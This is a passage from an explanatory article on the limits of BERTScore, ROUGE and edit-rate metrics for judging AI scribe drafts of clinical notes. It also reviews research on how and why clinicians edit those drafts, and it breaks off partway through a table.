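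A single score doesn't show what the clinician changed, as the trial's published example illustrates. The example is the plan for a patient awaiting bowel surgery who has had a gut infection. The draft plan has 48 words, and about 43 of them remain in the clinician's version, a precision of 0.90. But the clinician's version has about 114 words, so recall is only 0.38. The clinician added an instruction to continue a daily antibiotic until surgery, whereas the draft only advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. Memon and colleagues give a score of 0.624 for this example, but the score for the printed excerpt is about 0.53, so their figure may cover the whole note.

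### BERTScore

Edit rate and ROUGE treat a synonym as a complete mismatch. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". Two established word-matching measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference.

BERTScore compares the words' vectors instead. A language model first splits each text into *word pieces*. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones, such as drug names, may break into several pieces. The model then assigns each piece a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, so "cold" gets one vector in "has a cold" and another in "cold hands".

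The next step is to compare every piece of the edited note with every piece of the draft. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and can in principle fall to −1. The results form a matrix. With invented numbers, and treating each word as one piece, the matrix for Editor A's first correction could look like this:

| | denies (draft) | chest (draft) | pain (draft) |
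|---|---|---|---|
| reports (edited) | **0.85** | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| chest (edited) | 0.70 | **1.00** | 0.78 |
| pain (edited) | 0.72 | 0.78 | **1.00** |

Each piece then takes its best match in the other text, shown here in bold. This is *greedy matching*: every piece chooses for itself, and several can choose the same counterpart. If *e* stands for the *n* pieces of the edited note and *d* for the *m* pieces of the draft, the scores are:

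> recall = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all *e*, of the highest similarity between *e* and any *d*
>
> precision = (1/*m*) × the sum, over all *d*, of the highest similarity between *d* and any *e*
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Editor A's full note, 13 words are unchanged and match at 1.0. Suppose "reports" matches "denies" and "1000" matches "500", both at 0.85. Precision and recall are then both (13 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.85) / 15 = 0.98, so F1 is also 0.98. A real model would give a slightly different result, because changing one word also shifts the vectors of its unchanged neighbours.

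As with ROUGE, deletions lower precision and additions lower recall, but the penalties are smaller because each added word is still matched to the most similar word in the draft. If each of Editor C's three added words scored 0.80, recall would be 0.97, compared with 0.83 under ROUGE-1. Precision would be 1.00 and F1 0.98, the same as for Editor A. The added blood test would receive most of the available credit even though the draft contains no test result.

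Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. The weight of a word piece is its *inverse document frequency*:

> weight = −log(share of reference texts that contain the piece)

A piece that occurs in every reference has a weight of about zero, while one that occurs in only 1 of 100 references has a weight of about 4.6. The score becomes a weighted average of the best matches. In clinical notes, drug names gain weight, but "no" and "denies" are so common that reversing whether a patient has a symptom could count for even less than it does without weighting.

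### Why BERTScores from different studies don't compare

A BERTScore of 0.90 sounds excellent, but unrelated texts can come close to it. Although cosine similarity can in theory be negative, Zhang and colleagues found that actual scores fall in a much narrower range. To make them easier to read, they introduced *baseline rescaling*. They paired random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and model, and calculated the average score *b*. The rescaled score is:

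> rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Rescaling changes a score at the level of the random pairs to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. In an example from the BERTScore documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the same texts have an F1 score of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

With that baseline, Editor A's 0.98 becomes 0.88. A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.41, so it indicates much less similarity than a rescaled 0.75. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems, but readers can't interpret a score without knowing whether it was rescaled. Random sentences from the web set the zero point, but notes on two different patients would probably score well above it because they share headings, abbreviations and stock phrases.

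Scores also depend on the underlying model. The software supports about 130 models, each with its own vectors and typical range of scores. It uses one model for English and another for most other languages by default, so a Dutch hospital and an American one would get scores on different scales with the default settings. Scores vary too with which of the model's layers supplies the vectors and with the version of the supporting software.

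If the evaluator gives rare words more weight, the weights come from the study's reference notes, so the same pair of texts can score differently in another collection. According to the software's PyPI page, the weights become unreliable when there are few references. The documentation recommends that researchers publish the software-generated code that records the model, layer, weighting and version.

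### Notes that are too long

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translated sentences and image captions, which are much shorter than most clinical notes. Many of the underlying models can take in only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), including a marker at each end, so the software cuts off any text after the first 510.

Clinical notes can easily exceed this limit because the software splits many medical terms into several pieces. The assessment and plan often come last, so the cut can remove the diagnosis and the doses. A clinician could then rewrite the entire plan without changing the score. Adding text near the top can cause a different error, because it pushes text at the end of the edited note past the limit while the same text in the draft stays within it. The software then compares the full set of remaining draft sentences with a cut version of the edited note that lacks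 some of them.

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) avoided the problem by choosing a model that accepts longer inputs. Scoring each section separately would also help if no section is too long and clinicians haven't moved text between sections.

### One vector for a whole note

The most abstract approach represents each note as a single vector instead of matching words. Small and colleagues used it alongside their character count. Ten resident doctors edited summaries of 100 hospital stays, each of which had one summary written by an AI system and one by physicians. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. A model trained on clinical notes then produced a vector for each summary before and after editing, and the researchers defined *semantic change* as 1 minus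 the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

| | Characters edited | Semantic change |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries | 31.5% | 2.4% |
| Physicians' summaries | 44.8% | 4.9% |

By both measures, the residents seem to have changed the AI summaries less, but the percentages mean very different things. Small and colleagues describe semantic change as the percentage of the original meaning that editing altered. But cosine similarity doesn't measure a percentage of meaning, and two versions of one patient's hospital stay will have similar vectors almost regardless of the edits. To judge whether 2.4% is a small change, a reader would need to know how far apart the vectors are for summaries of two different patients, or for two summaries that differ only in one dangerous error.

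## What BERTScore and similar metrics miss in medical notes

BERTScore works better than word counting when a clinician rewords a draft without changing its meaning. It is much less reliable when the clinician changes the meaning by altering a single word, for example to correct a dose or a denied symptom.

### Where BERTScore beats word counting

*LEWIS* (2021), a paper on rewriting sentences in a different style, gives an example of BERTScore's advantage over BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences. When the reference is "great place, great food!", BLEU gives the higher score to the candidate with the opposite meaning.

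| Candidate | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| "amazing place, awesome food!" | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| "pathetic place, great food!" | 76.0 | 71.5 |

BERTScore puts the two in the right order, although turning praise into an insult costs only seven points more than using synonyms.

BERTScore also handles rearranged phrases. One translation that Zhang and colleagues examined had "Hungarian view" where the reference had "opinion in Hungary". BERTScore ranked it about where human raters did, but BLEU ranked it much lower.

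*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested this more systematically with German sentences that each had two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. One correct translation was the reference, and a metric passed if it scored the other correct translation higher than every wrong one. BERTScore passed in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%.

In the invented note, this tolerance should help with Editor B, who only abbreviated. How much it helps depends on whether the underlying model's training data included enough medical shorthand for the model to represent "BID" and "twice daily" as similar.

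### Opposites, numbers and hedges

A language model learns its vectors largely by predicting words from the text around them. Opposites such as "reports" and "denies" share a topic, a grammatical role and their usual neighbours. Both fit the gap in "Patient ___ chest pain", so training does little to separate their vectors, even though swapping them reverses the meaning. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors that distort the sentiment of a text, gives the same explanation for why "great" and "terrible" have similar vectors.

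Doses have the same problem, because "500" and "1000" both appear before "mg". Hanna and Bojar cite earlier research showing that BERT, the model BERTScore is named after, represents numbers imprecisely and can be insensitive to negation. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. That example came from a deliberate search for changes that BERTScore would miss, so it is close to a worst case. But when Zhang and colleagues introduced the metric, they also observed that it has difficulty detecting factual errors.

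"Left" and "right" also fit in most of the same sentences, and swapping them within a note can be harder to detect than replacing one with the other. Suppose a draft has "left knee pain, right hip pain" and the clinician switches the sides. Both versions contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 stays at 1.00. BERTScore can still match each word to itself in the other version, so it falls only as far as the new neighbouring words change the vectors.

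BERTScore can also penalize an added hedge less than a harmless abbreviation. If an editor changes "Knee pain due to osteoarthritis" to "Knee pain likely due to osteoarthritis", an established cause becomes a working impression, and the next doctor may look for other explanations. If "likely" has a similarity of 0.80 to its closest match in the draft (an invented figure), the F1 score for the 15-word draft falls by 0.006. Shortening "osteoarthritis" to "OA" with the same similarity would lower the score by 0.013, about twice as much, because a substitution reduces precision as well as recall.

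### One wrong word in a long note

BERTScore averages over all the words in a note, so an error counts for less as the note gets longer. If a clinician replaces one word and everything else matches perfectly, the score falls by:

> loss = (1 − similarity between the old and new word) / number of words in the note

Suppose "denies" and "reports" have a similarity of 0.85, as in the earlier example.

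| Length of note | Loss from reversing one symptom | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 0.0100 | 0.9900 |
| 150 words | 0.0010 | 0.9990 |
| 500 words | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

Rounded to two decimal places, the 150-word note's BERTScore would be a perfect 1.00. Edit rate also dilutes errors in long notes, but it counts the wrong word as a full error, while BERTScore here counts it as only 15% of one.

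The average also gives the same weight to "the" as to "denies", and the optional weighting for rare words doesn't help with a word as common as "denies".

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure what a metric misses by adding known errors to a correct text and rescoring it. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) did this with spine MRI reports. Harmless paraphrasing lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, and superficial changes to structure lowered it by 11.5%. Reversing a negation lowered it by 6.6%, swapping medical terms by 5.5%, and moving a finding to the wrong part of the spine by only 5.3%.

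A report with the opposite finding scored no lower on BERTScore than one that stated the same finding in different words. A paraphrase presumably changes many more words than a reversed negation, so the score may well fall more per changed word for the negation, but an evaluator sees only the total.

*CTest-Metric* (2026) added errors to CT reports. When a report had several errors, BERTScore fell by about 0.02. RadGraph F1, which compares the findings and their relationships, fell by 0.40, and GREEN, which uses a language model trained to find errors in radiology reports, fell by 0.61.

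These drops somewhat exaggerate the difference between the three metrics because their scales are not equivalent. If the BERTScores were not rescaled and the baseline was about 0.83, as in the software's example, a drop of 0.02 would be about an eighth of the usable range. That is still small for a report with several errors. The difference was also much smaller with a single error, which lowered GREEN by only 0.08 and RadGraph F1 by 0.09.

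*ReEvalMed* (2025) also found that BERTScore does not penalize clinically significant errors enough. Unlike *Beyond Fluency*, it found that superficial changes had little effect on the score. The evidence on harmless changes is therefore mixed, but all three sets of results point to weak penalties for serious errors.

*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a set of planted errors for notes from ambient scribes and explains why scores from ROUGE and measures of shared medical concepts should barely change when these errors are added. One error moves a sentence from the assessment and plan into the history, which leaves the words unchanged. Another deletes every mention of a dose or of the affected side. A third inserts an invented normal finding, such as "cranial nerves II–XII intact", which could raise the concept score.

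One of the planted errors adds a sentence of about 17 words to a note of 300 to 700 words. If each added word matched a word in the reference note with a similarity of 0.80, BERTScore precision would fall by about 0.01 at most, and F1 by about half that.

### Why edited notes are the hardest case

An edited note shares most of its wording with the draft, and every unchanged word is a near-perfect match. If a clinician keeps 90% of the words and the rest match at only 0.70, the BERTScore is still 0.97. Almost all the drafts in such a study would score within a few hundredths of 1, whether the clinicians had corrected dangerous errors or tidied the punctuation.

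Hanna and Bojar tested how well BERTScore works under these conditions, using German sentences with a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of it, and an independent human translation. One machine translation began "Women in Burkina Faso are branded as witches" and lacked a verb later on. The editor added "who" and "have", while the independent translator used a different structure and wrote "declared" instead of "branded".

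BERTScore had to rank the corrected version above the faulty one when the independent translation was the reference, and the independent translation above the faulty one when the corrected version was the reference. Random guessing would get each ranking right half the time.

| Error in the machine translation | Correct ranking, independent reference | Correct ranking, edited reference |
|---|---|---|
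| Wrong word order | 97% | 44% |
| Wrong word | 98% | 46% |
| Missing word | 97% | 46% |
| Wrong inflection | 100% | 50% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 73% |

Against the edited reference, BERTScore did no better than guessing except where the machine had left a German word in the English text. Its accuracy improved as the number of errors in a sentence grew. BLEU was far worse and was correct less than 13% of the time for every type of error.

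This is a serious problem for benchmarking. If the reference is an edited version of one scribe's draft, a second scribe's correct note has roughly even odds of scoring below the uncorrected draft. Monitoring doesn't involve comparing scribes in this way.

Another of Hanna and Bojar's experiments is closer to monitoring. It used sentences from essays by non-native English speakers, which several annotators had corrected separately. The researchers took one annotator's corrected sentence as the reference and compared it with another annotator's fully corrected version and with copies of that version in which they had left one to five errors.

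On average, BERTScore gave lower scores to the versions of sentences with more errors. Sentences with one remaining error scored 0.841, compared with 0.850 for the same sentences without it, and sentences with three errors scored 0.820, compared with 0.839. Averages over many notes could reveal a change in a scribe's error rate, but the differences are tiny and the errors were mostly grammatical.

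Scores depended much more on shared origin than on correctness. Essay sentences with five errors averaged 0.812, while pairs of correct translations in the other experiment averaged 0.587. The two collections differ in other ways, but Hanna and Bojar attribute much of the gap to BERTScore's sensitivity to style. They suggest that it is better suited to comparing very different systems than closely related ones or several outputs from one system. A hospital that uses it to compare a scribe's drafts before and after a software update is comparing closely related systems.

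Scores can be close together even when the references are not edited versions of the drafts. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) compared notes generated by three language models for 326 conversations, most of them synthetic. Each model was tested with and without its reasoning mode, and with and without a sample note to imitate, which gave 12 configurations.

| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average |
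|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Rating by an AI model (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 4.10 |

The narrow range is a problem because the order of scores within it is not always reliable. The configuration that the AI judge rated worst also had the lowest average BERTScore, but the gaps among the better configurations were a few thousandths and often smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

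### How scores relate to clinicians' judgements

The usual way to validate a metric is to correlate it with what clinicians think of the same notes. The early studies used systems far weaker than today's. In the 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues, the drafts came from ten versions of BART and covered only the patient's history. They contained on average 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. The researchers also compared 18 metrics with the practitioners' error counts. These are the correlations based on the highest score across the study's three references, alongside those for the number of sentences in the draft:

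| Measure | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Changed characters | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Number of sentences | 0.52 | 0.18 |

BERTScore predicted omissions reasonably well, but it predicted incorrect statements barely better than the length of the draft did. ROUGE-L precision predicted incorrect statements much better, probably because practitioners deleted or replaced them, which lowers precision. Much of this advantage came from measuring precision separately, since the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which combines precision and recall, reached only 0.53. The BERTScore figure also seems to combine the two, so comparing it with ROUGE-L precision is slightly unfair.

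Moramarco and colleagues recommended BERTScore along with a count of changed characters and METEOR, another word-matching measure. Their drafts varied widely in quality, which makes high correlations easier to obtain. A hospital whose drafts nearly all have one or two errors should expect lower correlations.

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, covered more ground, with 21 metrics and seven datasets. For three of the datasets, annotators with medical training broke each text into facts and counted those that were correct, incorrect, invented or missing. For the other four, which held separate sections of consultation notes, annotators highlighted wrong or missing phrases. A useful metric should have a strongly negative correlation with errors. These are the results for F1 scores:

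| Dataset | Pairs of texts | BERTScore: invented content | BERTScore: omissions | ROUGE-1: invented content | ROUGE-1: omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short dialogue summaries | 400 | −0.08 | −0.56 | −0.08 | −0.44 |
| Radiology summaries | 182 | −0.30 | −0.64 | −0.31 | −0.69 |
| Consultation notes | 54 | −0.49 | −0.79 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Histories | 3,397 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
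| Assessments | 3,141 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| Examinations | 2,144 | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Results | 540 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.20 |

BERTScore has almost no advantage over ROUGE, which counts shared words. The last five datasets matter most here because their reference notes began as drafts by summarisation models. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that the resulting overlap in wording may partly explain why ROUGE did so well. For the histories, the correlation between BERTScore and invented content is −0.24, so BERTScore accounts for about 6% of the variation in invented content.

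Edited references can't be the only reason for the weak results, because the 54 consultation notes came from the same collection and gave much stronger correlations. Counting facts may have worked better than highlighting phrases, which could count a repeated error twice. With only 54 notes, the stronger correlations may also be partly due to chance.

The recall version of BERTScore had an average correlation of −0.47 with omissions but only −0.19 with invented content. Recall drops when a note leaves out a fact but mostly doesn't when the note invents one, so this metric is a poor choice for evaluators who are mainly worried about hallucinations.

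Even these figures are somewhat inflated because of how the metrics were chosen. Ben Abacha and colleagues tried more than 50 metrics and variants, then chose the 21 partly for their correlations on two of the collections they later reported. *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for finding and correcting errors in clinical notes, nonetheless overstates the study's findings when it cites them as evidence that ROUGE-1, BLEURT (a metric trained on human ratings) and BERTScore "highly correlate with human judgments on clinical texts". The 2023 study did not test the metrics on MEDEC's own task, which is to judge a corrected sentence when the right and wrong versions may differ by a single word.

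### Copied text

A high correlation can also come from something other than clinical understanding. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023), six clinicians checked 29 AI-written summaries (245 sentences) against the notes of patients with HIV. They found errors in 18% of the conditions, treatments and other details they checked. BERTScore compared each summary sentence with related sentences from the patient's notes rather than with a reference summary.

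The best version of BERTScore had a correlation of 0.48 with the clinicians' judgements. The share of words copied from the notes, which can be calculated without a language model, had a correlation of 0.46. Clinicians tended to rate summaries with more copied words higher, but copied text could be out of date. One summary repeated "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, although the patient was by then gravely ill.

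The experiment also supports the concern about averaging over long texts. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a text given its source, had a correlation of 0.52 when Adams and colleagues scored sentences separately and 0.44 when they processed whole summaries at once.

### Recent comparisons

The most prominent recent comparison seems at first to favour BERTScore. In *MedHELM*, a large set of medical tests for language models, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with clinicians' ratings of 56 responses. They also tested a panel of three AI models that rated each response against written criteria. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

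| Agreement with clinicians | Visit notes (31) | Medical questions (25) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of AI models | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Other clinicians | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Bedi and colleagues emphasise the combined results, in which the panel ranks first and BERTScore slightly exceeds the agreement between clinicians. BERTScore's combined score is that high because of the medical questions. On visit notes, BERTScore came last and ROUGE-L almost matched the agreement between clinicians. But with only 31 notes, the 95% interval is 0 to 0.64 for BERTScore and 0 to 0.73 for ROUGE-L, so the study can't show which is better for notes.

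Some studies report much higher figures because they rank whole systems instead of individual texts. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), BERTScore's ranking of models on short medical answers correlated at 0.72 with human judges' ranking, compared with 0.98 for an AI judge. Averaging over many answers cancels out much of the error in individual scores. This helps a hospital that tracks monthly averages, but not one that uses BERTScore to choose which notes need further review.

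### Do clinical language models help?

Basing BERTScore on a language model trained on medical text, such as clinical notes, should help it recognise more abbreviations. Croxford and colleagues describe SapBERTScore, which uses a model trained on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms and their synonyms. This should bring "OA" closer to "osteoarthritis", but a list of synonyms is unlikely to help the model distinguish 500 mg from 1000 mg.

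Ben Abacha and colleagues gave medical terms twice the weight of other words. Averaged over the datasets, this changed the correlation between BERTScore's precision and invented content only from −0.30 to −0.32. Giving more weight to a drug name such as "metformin" doesn't help detect a mistake in the number after it.

They also scored long texts in overlapping segments to get around the 512-token limit, which 31% of the summaries in their consultation collection exceeded. This made almost no difference to the correlations, but most of the comparisons used separate sections, which are less likely to reach the limit, so the result isn't strong evidence against the method.

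Adams and colleagues found that clinical training could make metrics worse. Across BARTScore and two other metrics, the average correlation with clinicians' judgements fell from 0.50 for the general versions to 0.47 for those with the most clinical training. The general versions' scores depended more on how much text was copied, which predicted clinicians' judgements well in that sample. But in the quarter of sentences with the least copied text, clinical training raised BARTScore's correlation from 0.30 to 0.43. If BERTScore behaves similarly, a clinical model would help more with heavily reworded notes than with lightly edited ones.

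Faisal's results are slightly more encouraging. When BERTScore was computed with ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, average scores ranged from 0.789 to 0.835, more than twice the spread of ordinary BERTScore. The top-scoring model also matched the choice of two AI judges under all four conditions, compared with only one for ordinary BERTScore. But ROUGE-1 gave the same top models as the ClinicalBERT version, the differences were often tiny, and no clinicians rated the notes.

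A model trained to recognise contradictions may be a better choice than one trained on medical text. Ben Abacha and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, because its scores had agreed better with human ratings than the default model's in earlier experiments. This training may help the model distinguish "reports" from "denies".

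*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), an evaluation of a deployed scribe, used the basic BERT model to score drafts against the notes that telehealth clinicians submitted. Before relying on this or any similar model, an evaluator can test it on some of the hospital's own notes by changing a dose and reversing whether a symptom is present. The evaluator can then compare the drop in score with the drop from adding a few harmless abbreviations.

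## Why an edit is not always a correction

A metric that caught every changed dose would still lower a draft's score for Editor C's blood test and for a good sentence that a clinician rewrote out of habit. Distance from the edited note measures a draft's faults only if clinicians edit to fix faults, and studies of real edits show that they often have other reasons. Most of these studies come from one group at the University of California, Irvine, and probably use overlapping sets of notes, so they don't confirm one another independently.

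### What clinicians change

Guo and colleagues examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They selected only notes that a clinician had edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians edit drafts. Software compared the drafts with the edited versions and found 1,804 changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. The researchers grouped these into 713 "edit units", each made up of the whole sentences that a change affected. Eight doctoral students then labelled every unit with whichever of 11 codes applied.

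| What the edit concerned | Share of edit units |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness or empathy | 3.1% |

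The shares add up to 188% because many units received more than one code.

Clinical content dominates the table, and "language and style", which in this study means certainty and politeness, accounts for only 7.2% of the units. This doesn't show that the edits are corrections, because the codes describe what an edit is about, not why the clinician made it. The medication code covers the change from "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which fixes a nonsensical dose of an epilepsy drug. It would also cover adding a dose that nobody mentioned during the visit, or removing a drug that the draft recorded correctly but that has no bearing on the plan.

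The scheme also has no code for layout, although reorganising and condensing was one of the five broader patterns Guo and colleagues found in the edits. Clinicians turned long paragraphs into bullet points, numbered their plans and moved past operations into a separate field. The 7.2% for language and style therefore leaves out much of the editing of a note's form.

In the other four patterns, clinicians changed factual details, added specialty detail, changed how certain a statement sounded, or replaced conversational phrases with medical ones. Some examples are clearly corrections, such as a "hospitalization" that had been an emergency department visit, but others are hard to classify. One clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, with a suspected drug reaction, and the note mentioned a negative test for muscle inflammation. The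 scribe may have overstated what the doctor said, or the result may have come back after the visit, in which case the draft accurately recorded the conversation.

The coders did not always agree even on what an edit was about. Their agreement averaged 0.568 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Guo and colleagues call this moderate, and they settled the disagreements by discussion. Agreeing on the reason for an edit would be harder, because the researchers had neither the recordings nor any explanation from the clinicians.

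They also did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the edits were right. The 27.3% for medication is therefore the share of edit units in which a clinician changed something about medication for any reason, not an error rate.

### The reasons clinicians give

To find out about motives, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians who used the scribe made by Abridge. Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties. The interviewers showed them examples of edits and asked them to explain the changes. They sorted the answers into four broad reasons:

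| Reason for editing | Primary care (15) | Other specialties (15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional, readable note | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Specialty detail and completeness | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Billing, legal protection and evidence | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 11 | 6 | 17 |

Accuracy was the reason the fewest clinicians mentioned. But this is a count of clinicians, not edits, and a clinician who mentioned accuracy once may correct errors in every note. The interviewers had also chosen their examples to match the patterns from the earlier study, which may have prompted some of the answers.

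Some edits do point to a fault in the draft, and the errors that clinicians described could be serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. During another visit, a nurse came in to discuss chemotherapy orders for a different patient, and the draft included that discussion. The scribe also left out patients' statements that they did not have certain symptoms, and some clinicians added these to the note.

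It is less clear whether billing edits are corrections. A neurosurgeon explained that insurers approve certain operations only if the note shows several weeks of physical therapy or other treatment beforehand. An oncology clinician said that billing rules require far more detail about consent than a doctor would naturally discuss with a patient. If the patient described the physical therapy and the scribe left it out, the draft has an omission. If nobody mentioned it, the draft is an accurate record of the conversation, even though it lacks what the insurer requires.

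Edits for readability often leave the meaning unchanged. For example, a doctor asks a patient about "black stool" but expects the note to read "melena", the medical term for it. Clinicians also cut accurate passages because they found them too long or because the record already contained the information. Guo and colleagues conclude that "many edits reflect personal preferences" and recommend letting each clinician customise the drafts.

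The participants were volunteers from one health system, and most had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. Clinicians who gave up on the tool may have had more to say about its errors.

### Changes in wording

The Irvine group has also used software to track particular kinds of words through tens of thousands of note sections. This gives a better idea of how common some types of edit are, but it can't show why a clinician made them.

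In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for lay expressions that clinicians had replaced with medical ones. They used a dictionary of 71,386 pairs, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". They counted a substitution only if the lay term disappeared from a section and its medical equivalent newly appeared there.

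Among 71,173 pairs of draft and edited sections, the software found 7,576 substitutions, in 5.8% of the sections. Clinicians translated lay language even less often than that, because the most frequent substitutions included "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug", which hardly make a note more technical. "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in only 10 sections.

Most of the editing was cutting. Between the drafts and the edited notes, the number of lay terms fell by 28.1% and the number of medical terms by 29.1%. If clinicians had mainly been translating lay terms into medical ones, the number of medical terms should have increased. Substitutions accounted for only 1.2% of the lay terms removed, and Cho and colleagues conclude that clinicians mostly compress and organise the text.

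Removing a true sentence that nobody needs is very different from removing an invented one, but edit rate and ROUGE score both edits the same if the sentences are equally long. Wordiness might still count as a fault to a busy colleague who has to read the note.

Changes in certainty are harder to interpret. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 62,811 pairs of sections for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe", comparing the text clinicians removed with the text they put in its place. Only the new text contained a hedge in 4,803 sections, and only the old text did in 3,135. More sections moved towards uncertainty (3,440) than towards certainty (2,516).

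They interpret this as a tendency for clinicians to make drafts more cautious, but much of the increase may come from longer text. The replaced passages grew from an average of 3.8 to 5.5 words per section, or by 43%, while the number of hedging terms grew by 49%. The number of hedges per 100 words therefore rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0.

The list of terms could also bias the result. It has 386 terms that indicate uncertainty and only 46 that indicate certainty, so almost any added text is more likely to introduce an uncertain term than a certain one. Every uncertain term also counts the same. The most common swap, with 71 cases, replaced "likely" with "possibly". Most readers would see this as a loss of confidence, but it doesn't change the score if both words count as uncertain.

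Even when an edit clearly changes how certain a statement is, the edit alone doesn't show whether the draft was wrong. One clinician in the interviews complained of saying "possibly" aloud and finding a definite statement in the draft. Restoring that hedge corrects an error. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. If that clinician adds the hedge while editing, the draft may have recorded exactly what was said. The two edits could look identical in the text, and a reviewer would need the recording to tell them apart.

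Some edits may make a note worse. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 66,297 pairs of draft and edited sections for words from a list of stigmatizing terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the edited ones, and clinicians introduced such terms more often than they removed them. The search matched words without considering context, so some of these terms may have been harmless where they appeared. But where a clinician added a harmful one, an evaluator who used the edited note as the reference would penalize the draft for leaving it out.

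### How much editing varies between clinicians

In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words per note, while another who used the same scribe changed 69.3%. These figures come from the vendor's measure, which also counts added words. If they measured the faults in the drafts, the second physician's drafts would have been 36 times as faulty as the first's.

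Part of the gap could be real, since scribes may make more errors with some specialties, accents or noisy rooms. But the pilot also collected quality ratings, and these don't follow the same pattern as the edits. Physicians rated drafts from their own visits for wrongly included information, omissions, hallucinations and bias. Each draft started with 4 points and lost up to one point for each kind of problem, depending on how much harm the error could do if nobody corrected it.

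| Specialty | Median share of words changed | Notes with editing data | Median quality score | Range of quality scores | Notes rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 8.3% | 571 | 4.00 | 1.80–4.00 | 182 |
| Internal medicine | 9.5% | 364 | 4.00 | 1.40–4.00 | 115 |
| Otolaryngology | 34.4% | 21 | 4.00 | 4.00–4.00 | 26 |

Ear, nose and throat doctors gave the top score to every draft they rated. Yet the typical share of words changed was about four times as high in their specialty as in family practice, where some drafts scored below 2.

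One explanation is that the quality score covers only potential harm. A draft with no dangerous errors gets full marks even if the physician dislikes its layout and rewrites half of it. The otolaryngologists may also have been more lenient raters, since each physician rated only their own visits and no second reviewer checked the scores.

The comparison is fragile. The editing figure for otolaryngology comes from 21 notes by at most three physicians. Taylor and colleagues also did not link the quality ratings to the editing data, so it is unknown whether the drafts that received full marks were the ones physicians edited heavily. The result gives good reason to doubt that heavy editing means a bad draft, but it is not conclusive.

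With so few otolaryngologists, it is also impossible to separate the specialty's habits from those of one or two people. Cho and colleagues had far more clinicians to compare. They used an algorithm to divide 207 of them into three groups by how many lay terms they removed and how often they left such terms unchanged.

| Group | Clinicians | Average change in lay terms | Sections with no change in terms |
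|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −16.5 | 5.5% |
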